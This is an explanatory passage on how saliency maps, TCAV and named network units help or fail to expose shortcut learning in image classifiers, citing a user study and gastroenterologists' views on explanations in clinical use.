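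Saliency maps also often highlighted a visible tag even when the network ignored it. A highlighted chest drain is therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and the table gives the median answers. Some participants had been warned about possible shortcuts.

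| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only participants who had both the warning and the TCAV scores rejected the shortcut model, so the named concept helped people who already had a reason to look for it.

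The study didn't test units named by Network Dissection. Unlike TCAV, this method lets a developer check every unit against a long list of concepts without suspecting any particular one. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a result of this kind for a large model that processes images and text. When the researchers asked it to separate normal from abnormal CheXpert films, one of its top concepts was "wiring". The films that activated this concept most showed pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads.

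Even a long vocabulary doesn't help to name a cue that it leaves out. A developer can partly compensate by ranking all units by contribution and inspecting the unnamed ones near the top. Pahde and colleagues' relevance plots do this systematically. The approach works for objects that a person can recognise, such as pacemakers, but it failed for brightness.

### What doctors make of the explanations

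Finding a shortcut is mainly a task for developers, who can retrain the network. A doctor needs to know whether to accept the prediction for a particular patient.

Storås and colleagues showed their explanations to five experienced gastroenterologists who knew something about machine learning. Four liked the idea of explanations but disagreed about which kind. One preferred Grad-CAM, another preferred tables of concepts for groups of similar images, a third would choose between Grad-CAM and the unit heat maps depending on the task, and a fourth wanted several methods combined. The fifth wanted no explanations during procedures. Most wanted only one kind at a time, and several thought the extra information in the unit heat maps could be a barrier in the clinic.

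One of the doctors also worried that an explanation could reduce trust in a correct prediction if it showed that the model had relied on a part of the input that a doctor wouldn't. Storås and colleagues conclude that the explanations aren't ready for clinical use but can help developers and researchers.

These opinions about explanations don't show whether named units improve diagnosis. Wollek and colleagues' three readers diagnosed real chest films, but with saliency maps. A direct test of named units would give radiologists some predictions that are wrong because of a known shortcut, such as a drain left in after the lung has re-expanded. It would compare how often they accept those predictions with and without the unit names, and measure how often the names lead them to reject correct ones.
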